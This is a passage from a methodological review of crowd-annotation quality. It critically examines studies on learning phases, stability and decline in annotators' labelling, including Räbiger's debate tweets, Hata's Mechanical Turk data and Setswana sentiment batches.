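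The speed part uses the median time annotators spent on a tweet. The tweet with the shortest median time gets 1, the one with the longest gets 0, and the rest fall in between in proportion to their times.

Finally, k-means clustering split the tweets into two groups, placing each tweet in the group whose average score was closest to its own. Between 50% and 57% of the tweets fell into the easy group, depending on the university and phase. "Difficult" therefore means only that a tweet was harder than many others from the same debate.

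It isn't clear that the score should include speed. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, annotators took about as long over tweets they all agreed on as over tweets they disagreed on. But in *PhyGround* (2026), where people rated the physical realism of AI-generated videos, annotators spent the longest on the videos they disagreed about most. Slow labeling may therefore indicate a difficult item in some tasks but not in others.

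Disagreement is a better indicator of difficulty, though still a rough one. For the follow-up study, two of the researchers read 3,500 debate tweets and judged which were difficult, for example because of mixed feelings or missing background. The crowd had disagreed on 1,106 of the tweets, meaning that no label got more than half the votes. The researchers found nothing difficult in 327 of these (30%). They judged 295 (12%) of the 2,394 tweets on which the crowd had agreed to be difficult.

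The certainty part has a different problem, because the experiment uses the same kind of predictor to define difficulty and to measure its effect. A tweet counts as easy partly because similar tweets carry the same label, even though, as the researchers point out, the score uses only the predictor's certainty and not the labels it predicted. A predictor that copies labels from similar tweets could well benefit from training on these easy tweets, even if the annotator labelled them no more reliably than the rest.

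### Training on easy and difficult tweets

The researchers counted each annotator's first 25 tweets as early and the next 25 as late, and ignored any others. Within each phase, they trained one predictor on some of the annotator's easy tweets and another on the same number of difficult ones. They then tested how well each predictor could predict the annotator's labels for the remaining tweets in that phase. For example, they tested a predictor trained on five easy tweets on the other 20.

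They repeated this with training sets of two to ten tweets, at both universities, and with three measures of how similar two tweets are. That makes 9 × 2 × 3 = 54 comparisons per phase. For each, Räbiger plotted the two predictors' F1 scores for different numbers of neighbours and compared the curves by eye. A predictor counted as better if its curve was higher at some point and never lower.

| Phase | Ties | Easy-trained predictor wins | Difficult-trained predictor wins |
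|---|---|---|---|
| Early (tweets 1–25) | 31 | 13 | 10 |
| Late (tweets 26–50) | 12 | 36 | 6 |

(The individual late results in the paper actually add up to 13 ties, 36 wins for easy and 5 for difficult, which makes no real difference.)

These counts give narrow and large wins equal weight. For predictors trained on eight late tweets, the paper reports that the easy-trained predictor was ahead by 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points at Sabancı and by 2 to 6 at Magdeburg. When the difficult-trained predictor won, the two curves were close together.

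The distinction between a tie and a narrow win seems to have been loose. The text describes the comparison with eight early tweets as a tie at both universities, but the table lists it as a win for easy tweets at Magdeburg and for difficult tweets at Sabancı.

The totals also hide a pattern that appears when you group the individual results by the size of the training set:

| Training tweets | Early: ties / easy / difficult | Late: ties / easy / difficult |
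|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 18 / 0 / 0 | 10 / 6 / 2 |
| 5 to 7 | 10 / 1 / 7 | 3 / 12 / 3 |
| 8 to 10 | 3 / 12 / 3 | 0 / 18 / 0 |

With two to four early tweets, every comparison was a tie. The researchers suspect that predictors with so little training do badly whatever tweets they learn from. With eight to ten early tweets, easy tweets won 12 of the 18 comparisons, as many as they won with five to seven late tweets. With ten tweets, they won all six comparisons in both the early and late phases.

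So difficulty seems to make the same difference in both phases, but the difference takes more training data to show up in the first 25 tweets. It is therefore misleading to conclude that difficulty has no effect there. Noisy early labels could be the cause, since a predictor needs more examples when some of them are wrong. But the six wins with ten tweets come from two small groups of students, and only annotators with at least ten easy and ten difficult tweets among their first 25 could contribute fully to those results.

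### Could early mistakes hide the effect?

According to Räbiger, the ties occur because low-quality labels mask the effect of difficulty. To see how this could happen, suppose that an experienced annotator mislabels 5% of easy tweets and 20% of difficult ones, a gap of 15 points. A beginner makes the same mistakes but also flips a quarter of all labels at random. Some of these flips correct a mistake, so the error rates become 27.5% and 35%, and the gap shrinks to 7.5 points. When there are two possible labels, flipping a share *p* of the annotator's labels at random multiplies the gap by 1 − 2*p*.

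This only works if beginners make extra mistakes on easy tweets too. If they get the easy ones right and struggle with the rest, the gap should be wider at the start than later. Markiewicz and colleagues found that annotators revised "Liking" far more often than "Flattery", which gives some reason to think that practice mainly affects difficult judgements. But a student who hasn't yet decided what "factual" means could mislabel even a very simple tweet. Räbiger's results can't show how common each kind of early mistake was.

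The experiment also tests early predictors on early labels. Even a perfect predictor of the annotator's settled judgement will be marked wrong wherever one of those labels is a random mistake. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong, a true lead of six points shrinks to about three. You could easily mistake three points for a tie on a graph that runs from 0 to 1, as Räbiger's do.

Noisy test labels could therefore produce ties even if the easy tweets in the training set had much more reliable labels than the difficult ones. Early labels would still be noisy, which is consistent with a learning phase. But this explanation would weaken the paper's other conclusion, that easy tweets get more reliable labels only once annotators know the task.

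The researchers propose an experiment to test the masking explanation. Annotators would complete one session, take a break short enough that they don't forget what they have learned, and then label new tweets in a second session. If inexperience caused the early ties, results for the first 25 tweets of the second session should resemble those for the late tweets of the first, with a clear advantage for easy tweets.

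This would be a good test of whether the ties come from inexperience or from something that happens at the start of every session, such as settling in. It would be less useful for finding out which labels improved, because less noise in either the training labels or the test labels would bring the advantage back. To separate the two effects, the researchers would need to test every predictor on the same labels, such as those that the annotators had given twice without changing their minds.

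### Counting the same labels many times

The researchers used Fisher's exact test to check whether the two phases differ. The test calculates how often chance alone would produce a table at least as lopsided as the one observed. The p-value was below 0.0001 when they compared ties with wins for easy tweets, and below 0.02 when they compared wins for easy tweets with wins for difficult ones. Comparing ties with wins for difficult tweets showed no significant difference between the phases.

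The test assumes that the outcomes are independent, as the thesis notes in an appendix. They aren't, because each comparison appears three times, once for each similarity measure, with the same annotators and the same labels. At Sabancı, the nine early results are identical under all three measures, so the test counts nine results as 27.

Running the test on one measure at a time shows how much this matters. When comparing ties with wins for easy tweets, the p-value rises from below 0.0001 to about 0.01 with edit distance, 0.03 with the longest common substring and 0.07 with the longest common subsequence. The last value is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

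Even these values are too low, because the training sets overlap. An annotator has only about a dozen easy tweets in each phase, so a training set of nine and one of ten must share at least seven tweets. If an annotator happened to label a few easy tweets very consistently, the predictor trained on easy tweets would tend to do better at several sizes in a row. The only separate groups in the data are the two universities.

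It would be better to resample whole annotators many times and check how often the difference between the phases remains. Markiewicz and colleagues did something similar for their agreement scores, resampling whole dialogues 10,000 times so that labels from the same dialogue stayed together. Resampling annotators would also take into account the size of each lead, which Räbiger's method ignores. The late advantage for easy tweets appeared at both universities and may well pass such a test, but the published p-values don't reliably measure how strong the evidence is.

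### The easy-trained predictor gets the harder test

One flaw in the design actually strengthens the late result. The predictors have to label whatever tweets remain after training, so the easy-trained predictor uses up easy tweets and faces mostly difficult ones. The other predictor gets the reverse. Suppose that 13 of an annotator's 25 tweets are easy and 12 are difficult:

| Trained on | Easy tweets in test | Difficult tweets in test | Share difficult |
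|---|---|---|---|
| 2 easy | 11 | 12 | 52% |
| 2 difficult | 13 | 10 | 43% |
| 10 easy | 3 | 12 | 80% |
| 10 difficult | 13 | 2 | 13% |

If difficult tweets are harder to predict, this puts the easy-trained predictor at a disadvantage. If two equally good predictors each got 70% of easy tweets and 55% of difficult ones right, then after training on ten tweets, the easy-trained one would score 58% and the other 68%. A tie would therefore mean that the easy-trained predictor was better.

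It is safe to assume that difficult tweets are harder to predict. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) studied more than 10,000 tweets that crowd workers had labelled as offensive or not, and their classifiers scored much lower on test tweets that the workers had disagreed about.

The late wins for easy tweets therefore probably understate their advantage, especially with large training sets, where the handicap is greatest. The early ties become even harder to interpret. If beginners label difficult tweets erratically, those labels are especially hard to predict, and the easy-trained predictor is tested mostly on them. This could produce ties even if beginners label easy tweets well from the start, as common sense suggests but contrary to what the masking explanation requires. Testing both predictors on the same tweets would solve the problem.

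### Do easy items make better training data elsewhere?

Nobody appears to have published the two-session experiment or repeated the original experiment with other annotators. More evidence exists on the simpler question of whether easy items train better predictors, leaving aside the annotators' experience.

Leonardelli and colleagues ran a larger and better controlled comparison. Five workers labelled each tweet, and the researchers built three training sets according to how many workers agreed. Each set had 900 tweets, half of them offensive. A classifier trained on tweets with unanimous labels reached an F1 score of 0.746. The score was only slightly lower, at 0.734, with tweets on which four of the five workers agreed, but it fell to 0.639 with tweets that split the workers three to two.

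Räbiger's follow-up with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk suggests the same. As the share of disputed tweets in a dataset of fixed size rose from zero to half, a sentiment classifier's performance fell by up to 8%. However, the test tweets came from the same mixture as the training tweets, so part of the drop may be due to the test getting harder. In a smaller analysis of 174 tweets, one version of the classifier improved slightly as disputed tweets replaced the others, which Räbiger attributes to the sample size. The follow-up didn't compare the workers' early labels with their late ones.

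In other fields, the advantage of easy items is smaller or absent. In *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance*, Yang, Tar and colleagues (2019) got only a small improvement from leaving out medical texts they predicted to be difficult. *A Petri Dish for Histopathology Image Analysis* (2021) used tissue images labelled by seven annotators. Training only on images with unanimous labels gave worse results than training on all of them, while leaving out just the most disputed images helped slightly. The unanimous set was smaller, which may explain the worse results, but easy images may also be too alike to teach a model everything it needs. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* mentions the same risk for easy tweets.

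These results make it plausible that easy tweets trained better predictors in the debate experiment, but they don't show that the labels on difficult tweets were unreliable, as the paired comparison requires. When Leonardelli and colleagues read the tweets that had split their workers, they found many rhetorical questions and tweets that needed more context. They concluded that the workers had understood the tweets differently and had not been careless. A predictor could struggle with rhetorical questions even if the annotator has a settled view of every one, because the writer's meaning isn't clear from the words alone.

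Räbiger's design avoids part of this problem by training on one person's labels at a time, so differences between people can't affect the predictor. It still can't distinguish an annotator who labels difficult tweets inconsistently from one who labels them consistently for reasons that a count of shared words doesn't capture. Having people label the same tweets twice would distinguish these cases. Markiewicz and colleagues come closest to this, but they didn't divide their dialogues into easy and difficult ones. The debate tweets and the code are public, so anyone could at least rerun the original comparison with the same test tweets for both predictors.

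## The view that each annotator's quality is stable from the start

Most of the students who labelled debate tweets worked for a single session, while some crowd annotators repeat one task for weeks or months. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) studied about nine million annotations by such workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Quality hardly changed over time, although they had expected it to fall as people grew tired or learned how little effort they could get away with. They concluded that people settle on a way of doing a task almost immediately and then stick to it.

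### Nine million annotations

The annotations come from Visual Genome, a large collection of images with text about them. In one task, people marked parts of an image and described each in a short phrase. In another, they wrote questions and answers about images. In the verification task, they read 50 of these pairs and voted on whether each was right for its image. Only verification is labelling in the ordinary sense, since the other tasks involve writing.

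Hata and colleagues focused on people who had completed at least 100 tasks, which takes five to seven hours, and compared the start of each person's work with the end.

| Task | Period | People with 100+ tasks | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end | Average change per person, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image descriptions | 9 months | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% | 3.3 points |
| Question answering | 3 months | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 3.1 points |
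| Verification | 3 months | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% | 3.1 points |

Individuals changed more than the group averages did, because some improved while others got worse. Whether a three-point change is large depends on how much people differ from each other. Assuming scores follow a bell curve, the published spreads imply that one person's starting score and a random other person's final score would differ by about 7 points in question answering and a little over 4 in verification. People were clearly consistent in question answering. In verification, their scores were so similar to each other's that the result is weaker evidence that individuals were consistent.

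The millions of items had no answer key, so Hata and colleagues counted a description or question-answer pair as correct if most of the annotators who checked it accepted it. In verification, they counted a vote as correct if it matched the majority of three annotators. The researchers then judged 1,000 items themselves and agreed with the majority on 98.2%. Six months later, new panels of three voted on 15,000 items and reached the original decision on 99.3%.

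That last figure looks too high for question-answer pairs. If individual voters disagree with the majority 12% of the time and vote independently, two panels of three should disagree on at least 5% of the pairs. But the sample also included descriptions, which outnumbered the pairs by more than six to one, and annotators accepted nearly all of them. The check is probably good evidence that majority votes are reliable for descriptions, but weaker evidence for the harder pairs.

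People also got faster. A verification took 4.5 seconds at first and under 3.4 seconds later, and most of the gain came early. Their writing became slightly more repetitive, and about 7% of the long-term describers relied heavily on stock phrases that fitted almost any image. Those phrases were still true, so the accuracy scores did not reflect the change.

### Strict and lenient standards

Stable accuracy could just mean that people had worked out what the researchers would accept and were doing the minimum. To test this, Hata and colleagues recruited 1,134 people for a new verification task and randomly assigned them to a strict or lenient standard. Each task had 58 judgements, including three gold questions with obvious answers, such as whether "A very tall sailboat" described a picture of a woman in a white dress.

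A person's rating was the percentage of their last 30 gold questions that they answered correctly. The researchers rejected a task if this rating was below 96% under the strict standard or 70% under the lenient one, unless the person had got all three of that task's gold questions right. About half the people under each standard could see their rating and the threshold.

| Standard | Average rating, if visible | Average rating, if hidden |
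|---|---|---|
| Strict (96%) | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Lenient (70%) | 93.6% | 93.3% |

Neither the threshold nor its visibility had a significant effect on accuracy. The best evidence for the stability view comes from the people who could see a lenient threshold. They knew they were far above it and could have taken much less care, but they still averaged almost 94% accuracy.

The threshold did affect how long people stayed. Of the 267 who could see the strict threshold, 200 stopped once their rating fell below it. Hata and colleagues infer that people whose usual quality is too low leave instead of trying harder.

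I'm not sure the people who left were weaker, though.

 

Assuming the rating used only the gold questions seen so far, a single mistake puts an annotator below 96% until they have answered 25 of them, which takes more than eight tasks. Someone who gets 95% of gold questions right has a 71% chance of making at least one mistake in the first 24. Many of those who left may have been ordinary annotators who slipped once, possibly while still learning the task.

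The accuracy comparison also covers only the roughly 670 people who did more than five tasks. The gold questions were so easy that they measure attention more than judgement. An annotator who hadn't yet decided how to treat doubtful descriptions would still pass them all.

### Predicting quality from the first five tasks

If quality is stable, a small sample of someone's work should reveal it. Hata and colleagues tested this on people who had completed at least 200 question-answering tasks, using each person's average accuracy on the first five tasks to predict their accuracy on the last tenth of their work. The mean error was 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 when they predicted the same overall average for everyone. Using the first 200 tasks instead reduced the error only to 3.0. Five tasks take about 20 minutes, so a project could use this method to choose its long-term annotators early.

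The researchers also tried fitting an S-shaped curve to each person's accuracy. It did slightly worse than the simple average after five tasks, with an error of 3.7 points, but much better after 200, with an error of 1.4. The second figure makes the curve look better at prediction than it is, because for anyone who completed fewer than about 220 tasks, the first 200 include some of the work the curve was supposed to predict.

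The main study behind the stability view also reports a learning phase. The researchers tried fitting a curve because they had noticed that many people show "a very brief learning curve over the first few tasks" before levelling off.

Early scores can also predict later ones among people who are learning. *Using Simpson's Paradox to Discover Interesting Patterns in Behavioral Data* (2018) covers two learning sites, where users' first five attempts or lessons divided them into groups whose performance then changed in different ways. A good start can reflect skill or background knowledge that gives someone a lasting lead, even if everyone improves.

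### Room for a learning phase

Räbiger's estimate for the debate tweets was a learning phase of 20 to 40 items. A verification task has 50 judgements, so a phase of that length would end inside the first task. Suppose that an annotator's accuracy is 10 points below its usual level for the first 40 judgements and normal after that:

| Accuracy averaged over | Judgements | Apparent shortfall |
|---|---|---|
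| First task | 50 | 8 points |
| First five tasks | 250 | 1.6 points |
| First tenth of a typical long-term annotator's work | 900 | 0.4 points |

Hata and colleagues measured progress as a share of each person's total work, so the "start" probably covers several tasks. The spread of the starting scores supports this. If each score came from only 50 votes, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, but the published figure for verification is 3.6. Averaging over several tasks could easily hide a substantial learning phase.

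The question-answering predictions limit how large the learning effect could have been. Five of those tasks contain about 70 question-answer pairs. If the first 40 pairs had been 10 points less accurate than later ones, the predictions would have been almost 6 points too low on average, which is impossible with a mean error of 3.4. Accuracy during a learning phase of 40 pairs can therefore have been at most about 6 points lower than afterward. But writing a question about a photograph requires little learning, so Räbiger and colleagues would expect a small effect in any case.

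Annotators can therefore be stable over months and still have a learning phase in their first few minutes. This doesn't show that the annotators doing verification had one. Testing that would require plotting their accuracy judgement by judgement within the first task.

A short learning phase matters more when annotators do less work. For a typical long-term verifier, 40 judgements are less than half a per cent of their work. The other 3,736 verifiers averaged about five tasks each, so 40 judgements would be roughly a sixth of theirs. Together, these verifiers supplied a third of the votes.

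### People who leave

The analysis of stability leaves out those 3,736 people and covers less than 5% of everyone who did verification. Everyone also needed a 95% approval rating to take part, so the platform had already filtered out many people whose work others had rejected. In *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021), quality was substantially lower among workers with approval ratings below 99%, so such filters change who is in the data.

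Workers also drop out by choice, apparently more often when a task is hard. In the same study, 224 workers completed a sentiment task and 30 opened it but returned it. On a coreference task, which involves working out which expressions refer to the same thing, 216 completed it and 657 returned it. Far more workers did well on the sentiment task. If this pattern is typical, dropout distorts results most in the tasks where workers have the most to learn.

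Dropout can also look like learning, as it may have in the ultrasound study. If 50 annotators have a constant accuracy of 90% and another 50 have a constant 70%, their average is 80%. If 40 of the weaker ones leave after the first task, the average rises to almost 87%, although no one's accuracy has changed.

*Computational Social Scientist Beware* (Lerman, 2017) gives real cases in which this kind of selection reverses a trend. On the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, answers that people write later in a session are more likely to be accepted as the best, but among sessions of the same length, each successive answer is less likely to be accepted. This happens because people who write many answers in one sitting tend to write better ones, and they write most of the later answers. Selection could distort trends in labelling times in the same way. Facebook users seem to slow down as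 they scroll through their feed, but within sessions of equal length they speed up.

One remedy is to compare only people who did the same amount of work. Lerman also suggests shuffling the data. For annotators, this would mean putting each person's labels in random order, which removes any trend caused by learning. If the group's average quality still rises with position in the sequence, the rise comes from which annotators kept working.

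Hata and colleagues compare the same people at the start and the end, so departures can't create their flat line. But they include only people who stayed, which is harder to correct for. *Averaging Gone Wrong* (2016) shows that Reddit users who remain active post much more than the overall average suggests, and long-term annotators may be just as unusual. Hata and colleagues' results exclude anyone who began badly, would have improved, and left after three tasks.

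### Later studies

Evidence from image classification comes closest to confirming this view. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small images into ten categories, such as cat or truck. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) compared each worker's accuracy on the first 100 images with their accuracy on the second 100. Only 18 workers became less accurate by more than 10 points, and half of those had failed the attention checks.

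Mou and colleagues looked for declines and don't report how many people improved, though one of the three annotators they describe in detail did get better over the first images. Their design would hide most learning phases anyway, because workers completed a training phase before the 200 images, and a 10-point shortfall over 40 images would lower the average for the first hundred by only 4 points.

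Data from the search engine Bing supports the claim that differences between people matter more than changes within them. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, studied trained judges who rated web pages on a scale equivalent to 0 to 100. Scores rose by 0.013 points with each rating in a session, or 1.3 points over 100 ratings. Judges' average scores differed far more, with a gap of 13 points between the first and third quartiles. These figures measure how generous the judges were rather than how accurate they were.

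Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Dataset for the Validation of Truth Inference Algorithms*, conclude instead that a worker's quality is not stable. They studied six million labels from 2,413 workers on a Chinese platform, most of them given over about five months. The workers answered three-choice questions, such as which gesture differed most from the others. On some batches, a worker's accuracy differed from their overall accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Methods for combining labels also mostly worked better when they estimated ability separately for each batch, and the best one improved from 95.3% to 96.7%.

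Wang and colleagues take this as proof that ability changes over time, but the batches also differed in subject and probably in difficulty. A worker with constant ability would score differently on easy and hard batches. Wang and colleagues tracked accuracy from batch to batch for only two workers. Both tended to score similarly on neighbouring batches, but that may be because similar batches arrived together.

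*Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* is a more direct test on a harder task.

In this 2021 study, people searched the web for evidence and rated the truth of eight statements about COVID-19. They spent 299 seconds on the first statement and 180 on the last, and quality showed no clear trend. These figures cover only the 100 people who finished, out of 334 who started.

The researchers repeated the task with new workers in each of the next three months and also invited earlier workers back. Returning workers usually did at least as well as newcomers, which the researchers attribute to experience. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a later account of the experiment, adds that agreement rose in batches with only returning workers.

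Selection could explain much of this, because the people who came back had chosen to do so. Later newcomers also did worse than earlier ones. For 24 statements that people often misjudged, the number of judgements with irrelevant evidence and no real explanation rose from 27 in the first month to 166 in the fourth. Returning workers had their clearest advantage over these later newcomers. Comparing each returning worker with their own first attempt would be a better test of learning.

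Stability is least plausible for difficult, subjective judgements. Annotators studied by Markiewicz and colleagues kept an average of only 65% of their original labels for each social influence technique when they labelled the same dialogues again. Two annotators in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) were steadier when judging whether a style of phrasing in research papers was annoying, repeating their own label on 61 and 67 of 80 hidden repeats (76% and 84%). One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels was flat after the first fifth of the items. The other's jumped between two batches labelled on different days but stayed level within each.

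## The view that labels get worse as the work goes on

The long-term workers on Mechanical Turk kept up their accuracy for months, but there are good reasons to expect some annotators to get worse. They may tire, get bored and label without deciding anything, or gradually change the standard they apply. Rest should relieve fatigue, but there is no particular reason to expect it to restore the original standard.

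### Seven batches of Setswana tweets

The most detailed evidence of decline comes from *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues had three native speakers of Setswana, a southern African language, label 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The three, all students, first trained on 65 tweets in two rounds and discussed their disagreements in between. They then labeled seven batches of 500 tweets from mid-March to late May.

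Abdulmumin and colleagues measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which assumes that people labelling at random would use every label equally often. With five labels, chance agreement is therefore always 20%, whatever mix of labels the students actually used. This also makes it easy to convert kappa back into raw agreement:

| Batch | Kappa | Average raw agreement between two students |
|---|---|---|
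| 1 | 0.92 | 94% |
| 4 | 0.82 | 86% |
| 5 | 0.64 | 71% |
| 7 | 0.60 | 68% |

The overall kappa was 0.76, which is "excellent" by the usual convention and doesn't show the drop. Such a drop may not be unusual. Abdulmumin and colleagues note that agreement also fell from batch to batch in NaijaSenti, an earlier dataset of Nigerian tweets, though its creators didn't look into why.

The students sped up most between the first and second batches, while agreement was stable. Their speed had already levelled off when agreement fell sharply between the fourth and fifth batches, so anyone watching only the labelling times would have concluded that the students had settled into a steady phase.

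These findings are compatible with labels improving at first. The 65 training tweets are more than the 20 to 40 that Räbiger's students seemed to need, so the students here may have finished learning before the first batch. Even if they hadn't, 40 poor labels would be hard to detect in a batch of 500. The same person could improve over the first 40 tweets and get worse after the first 2,000. However, the students were still getting faster after the first batch, which by Räbiger's criterion suggests that they were still learning, yet their agreement was never higher than in that batch.

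### Were the students on autopilot?

Abdulmumin and colleagues suspect that the students became less engaged. As evidence, they counted how many times in a row each student gave the same label. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clear for two of the students, who also produced more runs of at least five labels from the fifth batch onward. It was weaker for the third.

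Longer runs sound like autopilot, but they can also come from a change in how often someone uses each label. If the tweets arrive in random order and a student uses label *j* for a share $p_j$ of them, the average run is about

$$\frac{1}{1 - \sum_j p_j^2}$$

A student who read every tweet carefully and used the labels in the proportions of the finished dataset (15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral) would average 1.6 labels per run. The average would be 1.5 for a student who used all three labels equally often, and 2 for one who used only negative and neutral, equally often. So the whole increase could come from students using "positive" less, either because their standard had changed or because the later batches contained fewer positive tweets. Shuffling each student's labels within a batch and measuring the runs again would test this. If the real runs were longer than the shuffled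 ones, autopilot would be a much better explanation, although tweets grouped by topic could have the same effect.

The disagreements might also show what changed, but Abdulmumin and colleagues describe them in two incompatible ways. Most were between negative and neutral (1,448 pairs of labels, against 420 for positive and neutral), which makes sense because Setswana political commentary is often indirect or ironic. In their analysis, they report that this confusion grew in the later batches while confusion involving "mixed" and "indeterminate" stayed negligible. In their discussion, they attribute the decline to growing confusion between all the categories and treat this as a sign of carelessness. If the confusion grew mainly between negative and neutral, the students may have come to differ on where to draw the line between those two labels.

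Harder tweets are another possible cause. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that agreement barely depended on a tweet's length or on whether software identified Setswana as its most likely language. Both are crude measures of difficulty, and neither captures irony. The conclusion that the same tweets would get more consistent labels under a better schedule is plausible, but the students never relabeled the tweets to test it.

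### The tweets that all three labelled within a minute

The three students agreed almost perfectly on tweets they all labelled within a minute of each other, and far less on tweets where more than a day separated the first label from the last.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
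| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Differences between batches probably explain part of this gap. The average time between first and last label was under a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the seventh, so tweets labelled close together come disproportionately from the early batches, when agreement was high for whatever reason. But batch differences can't explain the whole gap, because the best batch had a kappa of only 0.92 and contained 500 tweets, so no selection of whole batches would produce 901 tweets with a kappa of 0.98. Within at least some batches, the students must have agreed more on the tweets they labelled close together in time.

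Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students working at the same time had similar energy levels and read borderline cases in a similar way, with no other sessions in between to shift their criteria. The researchers link the growing gaps to the university calendar, since the fifth batch coincided with tests and deadlines and the seventh ran into the end of the semester.

Similar energy levels among the students don't seem enough to explain a kappa of 0.98, which means that any two students gave the same label about 98% of the time. If the line between negative and neutral is as ambiguous as Abdulmumin and colleagues think, three fresh and careful people working separately should still disagree on some of those tweets.

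Contact between the students would explain the result more easily. The software hid their labels from each other, and Abdulmumin and colleagues describe them as working independently, but students who sit in the same room or share a group chat can still talk. The counts in the table give some reason to suspect that they did. Suppose two students start a batch together, one taking 10 seconds per tweet and the other 12. They will be a minute apart after 30 tweets, and between one and 17 minutes apart for the remaining 470. People who merely work at the same time should therefore produce many more tweets in the second row than in the first. The table has 901 in the first row and 120 in the second, so the students were apparently moving through the tweets in step. They would do this if they were discussing each tweet, though they might also have done it without talking.

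If the students talked during the early batches and worked alone later, agreement would fall even if everyone labelled just as well as before, and the later kappas would be the more accurate ones. Abdulmumin and colleagues published the time of every label, so anyone could check whether agreement still falls across batches among tweets whose labels were made more than a day apart. That check would remove most of the effect of students talking, but not the effect of harder tweets.

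It also matters for their main recommendation, that annotators finish each batch within a window such as 48 hours, or even label the same tweets together in live online sessions. If contact between annotators produced the high agreement, live sessions would raise kappa without making the labels more reliable, and majority voting would lose the independent judgements it depends on. Their suggestion that annotators relabel a few training tweets at the start of every batch is safer, because it would show whether each person's own labels had changed.

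### Tired and inattentive annotators

Other studies compare labels with correct answers, which avoids the problem with agreement. In *Social Turing Tests* (2012), crowd workers and experts judged whether social network profiles, shown to each person in random order, were fake. Both groups sped up as they worked. The experts' accuracy held steady, but the crowd workers' accuracy tended to fall, which the researchers attribute to fatigue. Evidently, speeding up can be a bad sign in people who don't know a task well, even if it is harmless in experts.

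Radiology offers a better test of fatigue because doctors take breaks. Mou and colleagues draw on a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, which measured how similar each draft was to the final version after a senior colleague's review. Similarity fell during the working day and partly recovered around lunchtime, though less so towards the end of the week. We would expect this recovery from fatigue but not from a lasting change of standard. However, the similarity of two reports is only a rough guide to whether the diagnosis was right. The effect was also small. Mou and colleagues simulated a radiologist to test a system that decides when to consult a human, and they had to exaggerate the changes because the original ones were too small to affect the decision.

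For another test, Mou and colleagues used real annotators from CIFAR-10H, the collection in which crowd workers sorted 200 small images each. They followed three people's accuracy over a moving window of 20 images:

| Annotator | Attention checks passed | Accuracy during the session |
|---|---|---|
| 454 | 6 of 10 | Nearly perfect for about 120 images, then a sharp fall |
| 1004 | 9 of 10 | Fell to about 15% around images 100 to 120, then recovered fully |
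| 54 | 8 of 10 | Improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for a long stretch, declined in the second half, then partly recovered |

Harder images can't explain these drops, since other annotators stayed accurate on the same ones. With ten categories, an accuracy of 15% is close to guessing, and a tired person who was still looking at the pictures would get more of them right. Annotator 1004 had probably stopped paying attention for a few minutes. Averaging accuracy over the whole session makes such a lapse look like a moderate decline in skill, even though most of the labels are fine and a few are worthless.

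Annotator 54 first improved and then declined within a single session. Comparing the first 20 images with the next 20 would show improvement, while comparing the two halves of the session would show decline. But Mou and colleagues chose all three people from the few whose accuracy had fallen by more than ten points, so the curves show what drift can look like but not how common it is.

The quality of a group's labels can also fall without any worker getting tired. In the fact-checking experiment in *In Crowd Veritas*, the average time per statement fell from 222 seconds in the first monthly batch to 140 in the fourth, and the thesis suggests that this contributed to the lower quality of the later batches. But most of the workers in each batch were new, so the batches differ mainly in who took part. Workers did run fewer searches as they moved through the statements, but they may have needed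 fewer because they had learned to search well.

Studies of remedies for fatigue don't help much in measuring it. In *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues tested short diversions on Mechanical Turk to relieve tiredness and boredom. The breaks kept people working longer, which suggests that boredom makes annotators quit, but this result doesn't show how much boredom harms their labels.

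### Disagreeing with yourself more as time passes

If standards drift, annotators should agree less with their own earlier labels as more time passes. Abercrombie and colleagues review two studies that found this. In one, people matched the words of a text to those of its translation and repeated the task one week, two weeks or a month later. Their consistency fell steadily as the interval grew. In the other, people repeated ratings a few minutes to a few days later, and they were again less consistent after longer gaps.

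In Abercrombie and colleagues' own test, annotators who labelled the same items again after two weeks repeated 74% of their labels on average. They were least consistent when labelling sentiment and most consistent (81%) when identifying what a pronoun or similar expression refers to. An earlier study of hate speech labelling by Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) found very similar results after a similar interval.

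Self-agreement can fall even when label quality does not. People who see an item again after a few minutes may remember their first answer, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Most of the published checks that Abercrombie and colleagues found took place within a single session. As the memory fades, self-agreement drops even if the person judges every item as well as before. To show that quality declined, a study would have to find that later labels match the correct answers less often.

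Showing drift requires less, because the changes only have to lean in one direction. The hidden repeats in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* allow a small test of this. One annotator switched to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which looks like noise around a stable standard. The other switched to it twice and never away, and this annotator's "annoying" rate also rose between batches, from 5.6% to 10.0% for papers from 2026. Two switches are far too few to establish drift. The researchers had also analysed the first batch before the second was labelled, so knowing the early results could have influenced the later labels.

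Changes can be systematic in less obvious ways. When Shvets compared the expert's two readings of the Sumerian myths, the expert had assigned story functions in much the same order both times, but the two sequences started one segment apart. Counting matches segment by segment therefore makes the two readings look almost completely inconsistent.

### When the previous item influences the next label

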